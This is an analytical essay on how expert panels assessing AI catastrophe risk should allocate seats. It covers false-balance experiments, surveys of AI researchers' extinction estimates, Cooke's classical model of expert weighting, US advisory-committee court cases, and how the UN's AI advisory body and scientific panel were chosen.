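Koehler found a similar effect with film reviews. Participants saw how many critics had liked an unnamed film, and some also read one very favourable and one very unfavourable excerpt. Those who read the excerpts were worse at distinguishing films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The effect was modest, but larger when participants had to rate each excerpt first. This is a concern for panels because journalists tend to quote individual members and rarely print a table of everyone's views.

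Giving the majority more seats may not correct a false impression of balance. *Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism* (Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch, 2020) tested a similar remedy in three experiments, in which 887 people watched a mock television discussion about vaccination against a made-up disease. Some versions had three advocates of vaccination and three opponents, while others had five advocates and one opponent. Schmid and colleagues found no evidence that the 5:1 line-up reduced the damage the opponents did to viewers' attitudes. The ratio could still matter, and the viewers were university students watching a debate rather than ministers reading a report. Still, a convener who changes a panel from 20–20 to 33–7 shouldn't assume that readers will notice or draw the right conclusion.

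Telling people where expert opinion lies works better. In three experiments on climate change, Imundo and Rapp (2021) found that a contrarian view lowered readers' estimates of expert consensus even when the consensus view appeared beside it, whether or not the contrarian was an expert. A statement emphasising the consensus then reduced the weight readers gave to the contrarian, according to Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change* (2022). Koehler's participants were still swayed despite having exact percentages, so such a statement probably shrinks the effect without removing it.

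The evidence on warning people about false balance is mixed. Schmid and colleagues found that a warning before the discussion protected viewers. In *Fore! Does forewarning inoculate people against the false balance effect?*, Han, Snook and Day (2026) found almost no benefit. Their 307 participants read that nearly 90% of experts consider body language an unreliable sign of lying. Three comments from each side still lowered participants' estimates of this consensus and their support for policies based on it, with or without a warning.

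All the experiments that found distortion used questions on which experts largely agree. Koehler's results for the other two statements suggest that an even pairing does little harm when experts are divided. Whether equal seats would mislead people about AI risk therefore depends on what AI experts think and who counts as an expert.

### On AI, each side accuses the other

Roman Yampolskiy compares some doubts about AI risk with climate denial. In an earlier survey of those doubts, Yampolskiy wrote that it is important to "explicitly call-out instances of AI risk denialism", because unchecked denial could delay safeguards as it delayed action on the climate. Yampolskiy was not writing about panels, but by the same reasoning, seating such skeptics for the sake of balance could create false balance. In the survey, Yampolskiy also calls many skeptical AI researchers the wrong experts, because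 someone who builds AI doesn't necessarily understand its dangers, just as an expert on cement doesn't necessarily know where to put a building's emergency exits.

The comparison with climate denial is weak in one respect. Yampolskiy accuses skeptics of dismissing the consensus of the AI safety community, whose members presumably joined it largely because they were already worried. Agreement among them is less informative than agreement among climate scientists, few of whom chose their field to prove that people were warming the planet. Yampolskiy also grants that doubt about future superintelligence should be called skepticism rather than denial, since the evidence is weaker and nobody can test systems that don't exist.

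Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy later distinguished more clearly between denialists, who dismiss the dangers of AI, and skeptics, who accept that it poses some risk but doubt the extent. Many of the skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study called themselves concerned about AI, so they would be skeptics in this sense too. Objections to giving denialists a platform are therefore not reasons to keep such skeptics off a panel.

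The opposite complaint is that giving concerned experts seats on a panel treats speculation as equal to documented harm. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price, 2023) recounts how they contrasted "fearmongering narratives" with serious discussion of actual risks. Around the same time, the *Washington Post* called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk". Tucker and colleagues' complaint about the UN panel's priorities is a milder version of this view.

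Some skeptics also claim to be in the majority. Yampolskiy quotes two academics, Dubhashi and Lappin, who called the chance of a "singularity", or runaway growth in machine intelligence, exceedingly small and said that most leading AI researchers agreed. Yampolskiy replied that this misrepresents researchers' views and would be irrelevant even if true, since voting doesn't settle facts. He is right about voting, but anyone who takes this position can't dismiss the skeptics for being a minority among safety researchers.

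*Nature*'s complaint is about the type of evidence, so a survey couldn't settle it. Investigators can count abusive images, whereas a forecast of extinction rests on argument and on indirect evidence from today's systems. A panel could answer the complaint by grading the evidence for each finding, but not by allocating its seats differently.

### What would an even split have to match?

Surveys can help show whether equal seats reflect expert opinion. The most detailed come from a series that polls people who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the 2023 round, in which 2,778 researchers took part, about 15% of those invited. The survey had three versions of its question about human extinction, each given to a different group of respondents.

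| What the survey asked respondents to give a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Future AI advances" causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "Human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first version, "within the next 100 years" | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The second version describes only one way the first could come true, so it can't be more likely. Yet the median estimate for it was twice as high. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine, and the difference suggests that many respondents didn't have a settled number in mind.

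Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If a convener counts those people as concerned and everyone else as skeptical, a proportional panel of 40 would have 15 to 21 concerned members, so an even split would be close to fair. But this definition would oddly count someone who gives an 8% chance that AI ends or permanently cripples humanity as a skeptic. If the threshold were 25%, the concerned group's starting median in the 2023 study, fewer respondents would count as concerned and an even split would give them too many seats.

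Dividing a population at its median opinion always puts roughly half the people on each side, so any set of opinions can be used to justify an evenly split panel. The harm comes from filling the panel's two halves with people from the extremes, as the Forecasting Research Institute deliberately did in 2023.

The low response rate adds more uncertainty, because nobody knows whether concerned researchers or skeptics were more likely to reply. Suppose 40% of respondents are concerned. If concerned researchers were twice as likely as skeptics to reply, only 25% of the whole profession would be concerned, which is 10 seats of 40. If skeptics were twice as likely to reply, the share would be 57%, or 23 seats.

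Opinion has also changed over time, though it is hard to tell how much. According to Yampolskiy, a panel of the main US association for AI research reported overall skepticism in 2009 about an "intelligence explosion" and about large-scale loss of control. Giving worried and skeptical researchers equal seats at that time would probably have exaggerated the worry. In 2016, 352 researchers (21% of those invited) gave a median of 5% to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from human-level AI, with extinction as the example. In 2022, 738 researchers (17% of those invited) also gave a median of 5%, but in response to a different wording, the first in the table.

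LEAP's mid-2026 forecasts are more recent, but they come from a selected panel that answered a different question, so they can't show whether researchers in general have become more worried since 2023.

Whether an even split is false balance can depend mostly on who counts as an expert. If only AI safety researchers count, Field's survey suggests that giving half the seats to people who call catastrophic risks overstated would hugely over-represent a small minority. If superforecasters count, an even split favors the concerned camp instead, because their median estimate of extinction risk was far below that of AI researchers.

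Each definition of an expert has some merit. Safety researchers know the arguments best, but they largely selected themselves. AI researchers in general know the technology, but most of Field's respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence. On AI, a reasonable change of definition can therefore reverse the charge of false balance. Climate panels have less of this difficulty. Koehler cites studies in which about 97% of climate scientists, and about 97% of scientific reports, supported human-caused warming, so a convener would need a very loose definition of an expert to get an even split.

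### Should the costlier mistake get more weight?

Huw Price, a philosopher at Cambridge, argues that the two sides shouldn't face the same burden of proof even when both have real experts. Price's rule, "big bang, low bar," is that the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously.

Price starts with two examples from the philosopher Heather Douglas, who argues that scientists, like everyone else, should consider what happens if they are wrong. Emergency doctors treat many false alarms as possible heart attacks because missing a real one can be fatal. Criminal courts accept that some guilty people will go free because convicting an innocent person is the error they most want to avoid. If people wrongly dismiss a real danger of extinction from AI, eight billion people could die. Price concludes that someone who wants to set the danger aside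 needs a much stronger case than someone who wants to examine it.

Price suggests using commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per 10 million flights as a crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that threatens the species. The median skeptic in the 2023 study ended with an estimate of 0.12%, which is 12,000 times that limit. Even the least worried participant's estimate, 0.0001%, was ten times the limit. The comparison is loose, since the aviation figure is per flight and the participants' estimates cover most of a century. But if the limit should be anywhere near that low, nearly everyone on a mixed panel already agrees that the risk deserves attention.

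Price considers two objections. The first is that nobody has objective probabilities for AI catastrophe. Price answers that nobody had large statistical trials before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986 either, and the engineers who warned against the launch were still right. The second, known as *Pascal's mugging*, is that anyone could demand action by inventing a big enough disaster, however improbable. Price accepts that this is reasonable in general, but replies that experts' estimates for AI are far from tiny.

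A stronger reply is that the consequences of error should affect the decision but not the estimate. Suppose the evidence supports a 1% chance of catastrophe, and a government has decided to act on anything above 0.1%. An accurate report would make it act. If the convener has also packed the panel with concerned experts because the stakes are high, the panel might report 10%, and the government might adopt far more drastic measures than a 1% risk justifies. The same caution would then be counted twice, once in the government's threshold and once in the choice of panel. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued similarly in 1956 that scientists can report probabilities and leave others to decide what to do about them.

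This reply works best for a panel that gives numbers. A panel that writes prose has to decide when evidence is strong enough for a phrase like "serious risk", and Douglas would say that every such decision involves judgments about consequences. The panel could still state the threshold it used.

False alarms can do harm too. Price mostly asks for people to keep watching for a danger, which takes few resources. A long halt to AI development could delay medicines and other benefits, so the difference in harm between a false alarm and a missed danger is smaller for a halt than for a research programme. The rule also can't be used to rank dangers, because pandemics and nuclear war meet a low threshold as well.

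Price was writing about public debate, but the argument also supports including some panel members who can present the case for catastrophic risk, even if only a small minority of experts believe it. The panel also shouldn't drop the subject because most members find it unlikely. It doesn't follow that concerned experts should have half the seats.

### What US law means by "fairly balanced"

The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires fair balance in terms of both points of view and "the functions to be performed", so balance depends partly on a committee's job. In 1983 a federal appeals court accepted a committee made up mostly of business executives because its job was to apply private-sector experience to cutting government costs. The court didn't require seats for people who relied on the food programmes that might be cut.

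Courts have struggled to say more than that. When consumer advocates challenged the membership of a food-safety committee in 1989, three appeals judges split three ways. One found the committee balanced enough, and another thought the Act gave judges no usable standard.

Two recent cases tested the duty. In 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright picked five scientists for a Climate Working Group, whose July report questioned the severity of global warming, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration’s climate skepticism effort violated federal law, judge rules* (2026). Wright's stated purpose was to "provide clarity and balance", as the Climate Litigation Database's *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* records. The Act requires balance within each committee, so a one-sided panel can't be justified under it as a counterweight to earlier assessments that leaned the other way.

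The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited the group's report 22 times in its proposal to repeal the finding that underpins US climate regulation, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Court Rules Trump Administration’s Secret “Climate Working Group” Violated Federal Law* (2026). The Fund and the Union of Concerned Scientists sued. The government argued that the Act didn't apply, because the group had met only to exchange facts or information with officials.

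Judge William Young rejected that defence in September 2025 in *Environmental Defense Fund, Inc. v. Wright* (Young, 2025). He wrote that the group was an advisory committee because it had recommended a new approach to climate policy. He refused to block the use of the report in the meantime because the plaintiffs could still challenge the EPA's final decision. The order did not address whether the five members were balanced.

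The Justice Department then stopped contesting the claim that the Energy Department had broken the law, according to E&E News' *Judge orders DOE to release records on climate working group*. In their brief, the Environmental Defense Fund and its co-plaintiff had asked for separate rulings that the Energy Department hadn't followed the required procedure for choosing a balanced group and that the group's views were unbalanced.

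In the final judgment, in January 2026, Young declared that the group was subject to the Act and that the violations were established. Young also found that the government had repaired the harm to the plaintiffs by releasing the group's records. The department didn't deny that it had failed to assemble a range of viewpoints, Young noted, according to a news report reposted by the International District Energy Association (2026). Because nobody defended the membership, the case offers little guidance on how many members with other views would have been enough.

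The second case concerned the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the US government on vaccines. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. dismissed all 17 members in June 2025 and appointed replacements, and the American Academy of Pediatrics and other groups sued. In March 2026 Judge Brian Murphy, of the same Massachusetts court, suspended the appointments of 13 new members after finding that the plaintiffs were likely to show a breach of the Act. Murphy examined the membership and stressed how few of the members had meaningful experience with vaccines. But the ruling was preliminary and set no ratio of supporters to critics.

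In Murphy's reasoning, balance is largely a matter of expertise, which is closer to disciplinary balance than to an even split of opinion. If a US agency's only advisers on AI catastrophe were five concerned experts, it would risk the same kind of lawsuit as Wright. It could probably defend a panel with a range of relevant expertise and some real disagreement, whatever the exact numbers on each side.

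### When equal seats inform and when they mislead

Giving each viewpoint equal seats is most useful when a panel's job is to explain a real dispute among experts. Experts do disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe this century, under several reasonable definitions of an expert. The panel should report alongside its findings how opinion divides among experts outside the panel and whom it counted as experts, because readers are unlikely to work this out from the seat numbers.

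Giving opposing viewpoints equal seats misleads readers when the panel pools its members' estimates into one figure, or when it keeps the same split for questions where the evidence is much clearer. For example, a panel doesn't need equal numbers of believers and doubters to establish that people use AI to make abusive images. Most panels answer many questions with the same members, so a split that is fair for one chapter of a report can produce false balance in another.

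If 38 of 40 members of a panel split evenly between two opposing viewpoints endorse a finding, that is impressive, because people chosen for their disagreement have agreed. But if they divide 20 to 20 along the lines on which the convener chose them, the vote only reflects how the convener filled the seats and doesn't show how many experts hold each view.

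## What if seats are given by neither discipline nor viewpoint?

A convener who doesn't want a panel's votes to reflect how its seats were allocated can ignore candidates' fields and opinions. The main alternatives are to choose the most distinguished candidates, favour people who have forecast accurately, survey a large group anonymously, draw lots, or exclude people with a financial stake. A convener can also balance the reviewers instead of the members. Each method prevents a particular abuse, and some do it well. But they all need a rule for who is eligible, and that rule can skew a panel's opinions as much as a formula for allocating seats can.

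### Choosing on merit

Choosing members on merit, which the UN weighed alongside geography for its AI panel, mainly protects against patronage, because a minister can't easily seat a friend who has done no relevant work. Some evidence also suggests that expertise improves judgment. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical training institution gave more precise estimates of technical quantities than students did, and judged their own uncertainty better.

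Someone still has to judge merit, and the obvious measures favour the largest field. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1,000 people apply, 700 of them computer scientists, and the convener shortlists everyone with more than 10,000 citations. Researchers in big, fast-publishing fields collect citations more easily, so suppose 8% of the computer scientists pass and 2% of the others. The shortlist then has 56 computer scientists and six others. A panel of 40 in the same proportions would have 36 computer scientists, or 90%, though they made up 70% of the applicants.

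Comparing candidates only with others in their own field would remove the extra advantage, but computer scientists would still get about 28 seats because more of them applied. The convener would also have to assign everyone to a field, which is most of the work of balancing a panel by discipline.

Prizes have the same problem. The Turing Award goes to computer scientists, and a specialist in liability law or power grids has no equally famous prize to list on an application. A committee of peers could look past citations and prizes, but its members may favour work they already know, and someone would also have to choose the committee.

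Merit also doesn't determine which opinions get onto the panel. Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun would both pass any reasonable test of merit. If one seat is left, the convener has to use some other criterion to choose between them, and that choice decides whether the panel includes Bengio's risk estimate of 20% or LeCun's, which is near zero.

### Cooke's classical model

A convener can test experts for accuracy instead of asking who is eminent. The best-known way to do this is the *classical model*, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in 1991. Experts first answer *seed questions* about their field, for which only the convener knows the answers. Their scores then determine how much weight their judgments get on the panel's actual questions.

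For each seed question, an expert gives the three figures that they think the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These figures divide the possible values into four bands. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value in the lowest band, nine in each of the two middle bands and one in the highest. The *calibration* score is the probability that an expert whose stated chances were correct would depart from that pattern at least as far as this expert did.

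*Informativeness* measures how narrow the ranges are. An expert who says that a percentage lies between 0 and 100 will never be wrong, but provides no information. The model multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off.

In the invented example below, the possible answers run from 0 to 100, and each expert gives the same three figures for all 20 questions.

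| Expert | Figures given | True values in each band | Calibration | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20, 50, 80 | 1, 8, 10, 1 | 0.97 | 0.23 | 63% |
| B | 40, 50, 60 | 3, 7, 7, 3 | 0.10 | 1.15 | 35% |
| C | 40, 50, 60 | 4, 6, 6, 4 | 0.006 | 1.15 | 2% |

To score B's calibration, the convener compares the observed counts with the expected ones:

2 × [3 ln(3/1) + 7 ln(7/9) + 7 ln(7/9) + 3 ln(3/1)] ≈ 6.1

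According to a standard statistical table (chi-squared with three degrees of freedom), a perfectly calibrated expert would score 6.1 or higher about 10% of the time. For informativeness, the convener compares the probability B gave each band with the share of the scale that the band covers. B's two outer bands each have 5% of the probability and 40% of the scale, and the two inner bands each have 45% and 10%:

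0.1 × ln(0.05/0.4) + 0.9 × ln(0.45/0.1) ≈ 1.15

B and C gave equally wide ranges, but two more of the 20 true values fell outside C's, which cut C's weight from 35% to 2%. The model is designed to penalize poor calibration this heavily so that nobody can make up for being wrong by being precise.

The World Health Organization used the model in 2013 and 2014 to estimate how much disease comes from contaminated food and other sources. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues analysed the scores of its 72 experts in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* (2016). Each expert answered 10 to 15 seed questions, one of which was about the rate of a common food-borne infection in the European Union. Only four of the 72 (6%) reached a calibration score of 0.05, compared with 29% of experts in other studies. They were new to the method and took part remotely, which probably lowered their scores.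 Still, the result suggests that a convener shouldn't assume that people who know a subject can judge their own uncertainty about it.

The experts who gave the narrowest ranges also tended to be the worst calibrated. This is a good reason not to fill a panel with the people who sound most confident.

Simple averages of each panel's answers were well calibrated but vague, with an average informativeness of about 0.5. Cooke's weights raised informativeness to 1.14 with little loss of calibration. On the combined score, the weighted answers beat the simple averages in 69% of 112 panels, though many panels shared members, so these weren't 112 independent tests. In 33 earlier studies, weighting had beaten simple averaging 97% of the time.

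Those win rates overstate how well the method performs. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that earlier comparisons picked the winner using the same product that sets the weights, calculated from the same seed questions. The comparison in the WHO study has this weakness too. It wasn't practical for Aspinall and colleagues to test the weights on separate questions, but they cite other research that did so and still favoured weighting.

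Seed questions also take up experts' time. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites an estimate that the model probably needs more than ten of them to work well.

The calibration score also treats every seed question as an independent test. If ten questions all depend on one trend and the trend surprises everyone, a well-calibrated expert can miss all ten. Calleo (2026) simulated this in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* and found that the usual score could reject up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real social-science studies, Calleo estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions held only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

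An AI panel would be especially prone to this problem, because benchmark scores, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete all depend on how fast the underlying models improve. The convener could add seed questions about power grids, cybercrime and employment. But specialists do best on their own subjects, so the mix of questions would determine whose opinions count most. Under Cooke's model, people who would have argued over seats are likely to argue over the seed questions instead.

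### Who has the better record on AI?

Superforecasters have mostly done worse than AI specialists at forecasting AI progress. Their forecasting records are appealing as a basis for choosing AI risk panelists because superforecasters earned them in open competition.

In the Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters underestimated AI more than experts did on all three language-model benchmarks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts had given probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% to the actual results, while superforecasters had given 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

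The gap has persisted in newer forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored a range of forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion by July. Todd, who also forecasts for LEAP, had expected AI to score 32% on the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark by the end of 2026. That was higher than most of the panel's forecasts, but AI reached 94% by September.

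Specialists have also made very large errors. In a December 2024 survey that Todd cites, the median AI researcher expected AI to first solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

The evidence from earlier contests is mixed. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran several between 2021 and 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), machine-learning researchers had improved by the second year, while superforecasters kept underestimating benchmark results. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that, in the same contests, experts underestimated progress even more than forecasters did. The two accounts may refer to different rounds. Either way,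 the case against superforecasters depends mainly on later evidence.

That evidence is also weaker than it looks from the number of missed questions. By Calleo's reasoning, someone who underestimated results on four AI benchmarks may have made only one mistake, about the speed of AI progress.

Superforecasters may since have corrected the mistake. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* compares LEAP's forecasts from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. On a ten-level scale of a technology's importance, superforecasters' average expectation for AI in 2040 rose by 0.39, about twice as much as experts'. In the 2026 forecasts, the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks fairly reliably by 2028, while the median expert said 2030. A convener who excluded superforecasters in 2026 because they had predicted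 progress that was too slow would have removed the group that now expects faster progress.

A panel that gave its seats strictly to whoever had best predicted AI progress might be full of AI company executives with billions of dollars at stake in its conclusions. In Todd's scoring, the leaders of AI companies did well because they were only slightly too optimistic about how fast AI would improve.

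A panel chosen only for accuracy might also have to include software. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI forecasting bots, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance. Few governments would give a bot a vote on how dangerous AI is, which suggests that they want more than accuracy from panelists, such as accountability for what they sign.

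Even a perfect record of forecasting AI progress would settle only part of the dispute. LEAP's median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills over a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Someone who accepts both figures and gives rapid progress a 20% chance should estimate the overall risk at 3.6%, ignoring any middle case. Raising the chance of rapid progress to 60% would nearly double that estimate, to 6.8%, whereas the two camps in the Institute's 2023 study differed by a factor of more than 150.

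A forecasting record is more useful for deciding who qualifies for a seat than for ranking those who do. In the Persuasion Tournament, the most and least accurate groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Educated members of the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant. A short forecasting test could therefore screen out people who are bad at estimating probabilities, but it would probably be little help in deciding which of the remaining candidates to trust on extinction.

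### What 272 anonymous experts can and can't fix

A convener can also make each seat matter less by having hundreds of them. Saeri and colleagues surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025. For each risk on which they claimed expertise, the experts rated severity by dividing 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

The main result is that 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years if governments and companies carried on as they were. Catastrophic harm meant more than a million deaths, a loss of over $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The count of 18 is approximate. The average for false information, for example, was 12.8%, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 8.9% to 18.1%. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes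 to the definitions could move some risks across the 10% line.

Anonymity protects against deference, and on a panel of 272, replacing any one person would barely change an average. But if the people who agree to take part differ from those who don't, adding more people like those already on the panel won't correct the bias. Members' errors may also be correlated. With a modest correlation of 0.1, the formula for correlated errors makes a panel of 272 equivalent to about ten independent experts, and a panel of 40 equivalent to about eight.

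The sample was lopsided. Of the 211 experts who gave a region, 79% came from North America or Europe, and two (0.9%) came from Africa. Two thirds of all the experts were men, and only nine experts worked at leading AI companies. Some had signed up through a public form. The team also invited 826 people, directly or through colleagues' nominations, and 20% of them completed the survey. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts.

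It is hard to tell whether any of this affected the ratings, because the study does not break them down by region, employer or gender. The data are public, so other researchers could try, but it would be pointless for Africa, which had only two experts in the study. Weighting the answers by population would make each of them count for more than 9% of the result, because the continent has nearly a fifth of the world's people.

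Letting people rate only their own subjects keeps out uninformed guesses, but it also splits the study into 24 overlapping panels, each made up of people who chose that subject. For instance, 125 experts claimed expertise in AI systems that pursue their own goals, and 34 in environmental harm. If researchers tend to enter a field because its dangers worry them, a risk could rank high partly because its specialists were already worried about it. Having every expert rate a few risks outside their own field would have shown how large this effect is.

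Anonymous panels also have a role like the drafter's, which is summarizing the experts' comments. Between rounds, experts could read one another's comments in full, but they also got a summary written by a language model. A summary that gave more room to one side's arguments could shift the final ratings without anyone noticing.

### Drawing lots

In a lottery, the convener defines a pool of qualified people and draws the panel at random. This is the surest protection against hand-picking because nobody chooses the individual members. It also produces a panel that resembles the pool on average, including in opinions, without anyone having to ask candidates what they think.

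Any single draw can still come out lopsided. If 40% of a large pool are concerned experts, a panel of 40 will have 16 of them on average, and about 96% of draws will produce between 10 and 22. Concerned experts would get a majority in about 7% of draws, compared with 25% for an 11-member panel. Random selection therefore suits large panels better than small ones. The convener could reduce the variation by drawing separately within each field or camp, but that would bring back balancing by discipline or viewpoint.

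Random selection is rare in science advice. Governments have used it mainly for citizens' assemblies, such as the one in which 150 members of the public advised France on climate policy in 2019 and 2020. Members of these assemblies hear from experts chosen by someone else. New Zealand's Health Research Council has drawn lots among qualifying applications for one kind of research grant, but that lottery allocates money and doesn't select people to write a joint report.

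The closest parallel may be the random draw of judges in US appeals courts. It stops a chief judge from steering a case toward friendly colleagues, but it doesn't change the court's make-up, which depends on who was president when seats became vacant.

A lottery can make the pool easier to manipulate because applicants only have to be eligible to have a chance of a seat, whereas they would have to outcompete other candidates if a committee judged them one by one. Suppose 2,600 qualified people apply to a panel of 40, and then a campaign group persuades 500 qualified supporters to apply too. The group can expect about six seats in a lottery.

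### Excluding interests, and tolerating opinions

The US National Academies, which advise the government on science, distinguish conflicts of interest from bias, two problems that arguments about balance often confuse. In their policy, a *conflict of interest* is an interest, usually financial, that could significantly impair a person's objectivity or give someone an unfair competitive advantage. It depends on the person's situation, however honest they are. A *bias* is a leaning that comes from a person's views or close identification with a group. The Academies normally keep people with a relevant conflict off a committee, unless they can't avoid the appointment and they publicly disclose the conflict. They can appoint people with a bias and balance them with others, though they may reject someone who won't consider contrary evidence.

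By this standard, an employee with shares in an AI company has a conflict on a panel that could recommend limits on the company's products. A professor who has called talk of human extinction from AI silly, or who has called for a halt to AI development, has only a bias. The hard cases are in between, such as a researcher at a charity that exists to prevent AI catastrophe, who has no shares to protect but might lose a job if donors decided that the danger was small.

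The rule protects a panel against people who would profit from its conclusions, and it is fairly easy to apply because a convener can check employment and shareholdings more easily than open-mindedness. Its main drawback is that the panel loses knowledge. Company staff know things about unreleased models that outsiders don't, and they do much of the thinking about oversight. "International Institutions for Advanced AI", a 2023 paper by Ho and colleagues, had 11 authors, five of whom were working for Google DeepMind or OpenAI, one as a contractor. A panel can recover some of that knowledge by inviting company staff to give evidence and then leave before members decide what to write.

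Disclosure is a weaker safeguard. Commonwealth Bank of Australia funded Saeri and colleagues' study and reviewed its design, and the experts rated finance among the sectors most vulnerable to AI. Saeri and colleagues disclose the funding and state that the bank didn't influence the results, so readers can judge for themselves. There is no sign that the funding affected the results.

Excluding people with conflicts of interest removes one reason to distrust a panel, but it isn't meant to make the panel's opinions representative. A convener could reject everyone with a financial stake and still appoint forty independent academics who all expect catastrophe. The National Academies' policy addresses this by requiring committees to balance their members' biases after removing conflicts.

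### Balancing the reviewers and the evidence

A convener who can't balance a panel's members can try to balance its reviewers. The National Academies send each draft report to independent reviewers with a range of views. The committee has to respond to every comment and doesn't learn who the reviewers are until the report comes out. The IPCC lets anyone who declares relevant expertise register as a reviewer. Its 2021 report on the physical science of climate change drew more than 78,000 comments.

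Reviewing a report takes far less time than holding a seat. A skeptic who wouldn't give three years to a panel on AI catastrophe might well spend a weekend criticizing its draft. Review also suits a one-sided panel, whose members may never have had to defend an assumption they all share. But reviewers can only demand a reply, not write the text, so a panel of concerned experts could answer every objection and change nothing. Publishing the comments and replies alongside the report, as the IPCC does, at least lets readers see which objections the panel rejected and why.

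Open review can also be unbalanced, because organised groups can send in thousands of comments. A convener who instead invites reviewers by name can include both camps, but is then balancing by viewpoint after all. This matters less than it would on the panel itself. Reviewers don't vote on the findings, so an even split among them doesn't suggest to readers that expert opinion is evenly divided.

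Balancing the evidence means controlling what the members read. Medical reviewers often fix their search terms and quality standards before they look at any studies, so they can't leave out results they dislike. The experiment on British doctors' groups gives this approach some support, since the groups given a literature review agreed with published research more often.

On AI risk, the rule for which evidence to include would be as contentious as any seat formula. If a panel accepts only peer-reviewed papers, it loses most of what companies and safety groups have published about the newest models, and concerned experts will object. If it accepts everything, it has to weigh company reports that outsiders cannot fully check. As a compromise, each camp could name the ten documents it considers strongest, and every member could read them all before the first meeting.

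## How were the UN's AI panels chosen, and did that shape their findings?

The UN has convened two expert bodies on AI and did not reserve seats on either for people with particular views of how dangerous AI is. The High-Level Advisory Body on AI recommended policy in 2023 and 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report in July 2026. The panel's membership seems to have influenced what that report covers, including its choice of individual examples. There is much less evidence that the membership made the report more alarming.

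### The Advisory Body

The Advisory Body's 39 members came from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups. Carme Artigas, then a junior minister in Spain, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, co-chaired it. The members held very different views on AI. Jaan Tallinn, who helped build Skype, funds research on existential risk, while Abeba Birhane is known for exposing racist and sexist material in the data that companies use to train AI.

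The interim report of the UN Secretary-General's AI Advisory Body (2023) began with benefits, such as scientific discovery and better public health in developing countries. For the final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, UN staff polled 348 experts in May 2024 about harms over the next 18 months. Most were worried, and damage to the reliability of public information was near the top of their concerns. The short time span favoured present harms regardless of which experts answered, because someone who expected an AI catastrophe in the 2040s could truthfully have reported little concern about that period.

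The final report grouped risks by who or what they would hurt, such as individuals, societies, economies and the environment. Tallinn and Birhane could both accept that grouping, since it doesn't rank the dangers. The mix of members may explain the choice, but any committee of 39 that had to agree on a text might have chosen something similar. Nobody seems to have published an account tracing the grouping to the membership.

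### How the UN picked forty scientists

The General Assembly created the scientific panel by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. The resolution's selection criteria cover expertise, discipline, gender, region and the inclusion of developing countries, but not a candidate's opinion of AI risk.

The call for candidates was open for about five weeks, and roughly one applicant in 65 got a seat. The United Nations limited CVs to three pages and required applications in English, which may have put off some good candidates who work in other languages. Guterres said the reviewers were the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency. The United Nations says the same three bodies staff the panel's secretariat.

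The General Assembly appointed all forty panel members in February 2026. The United States had requested a recorded vote, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The vote was 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining (Desmarais, 2026). Two of the members are American, and no country has more than two.

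The US probably objected to the UN's role. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told the Security Council that the US rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. Ukraine's reason for abstaining is not well documented, but it may have been that the list included a Russian, Andrei Neznamov. Neither country seems to have complained that the members were too worried about AI, or not worried enough.

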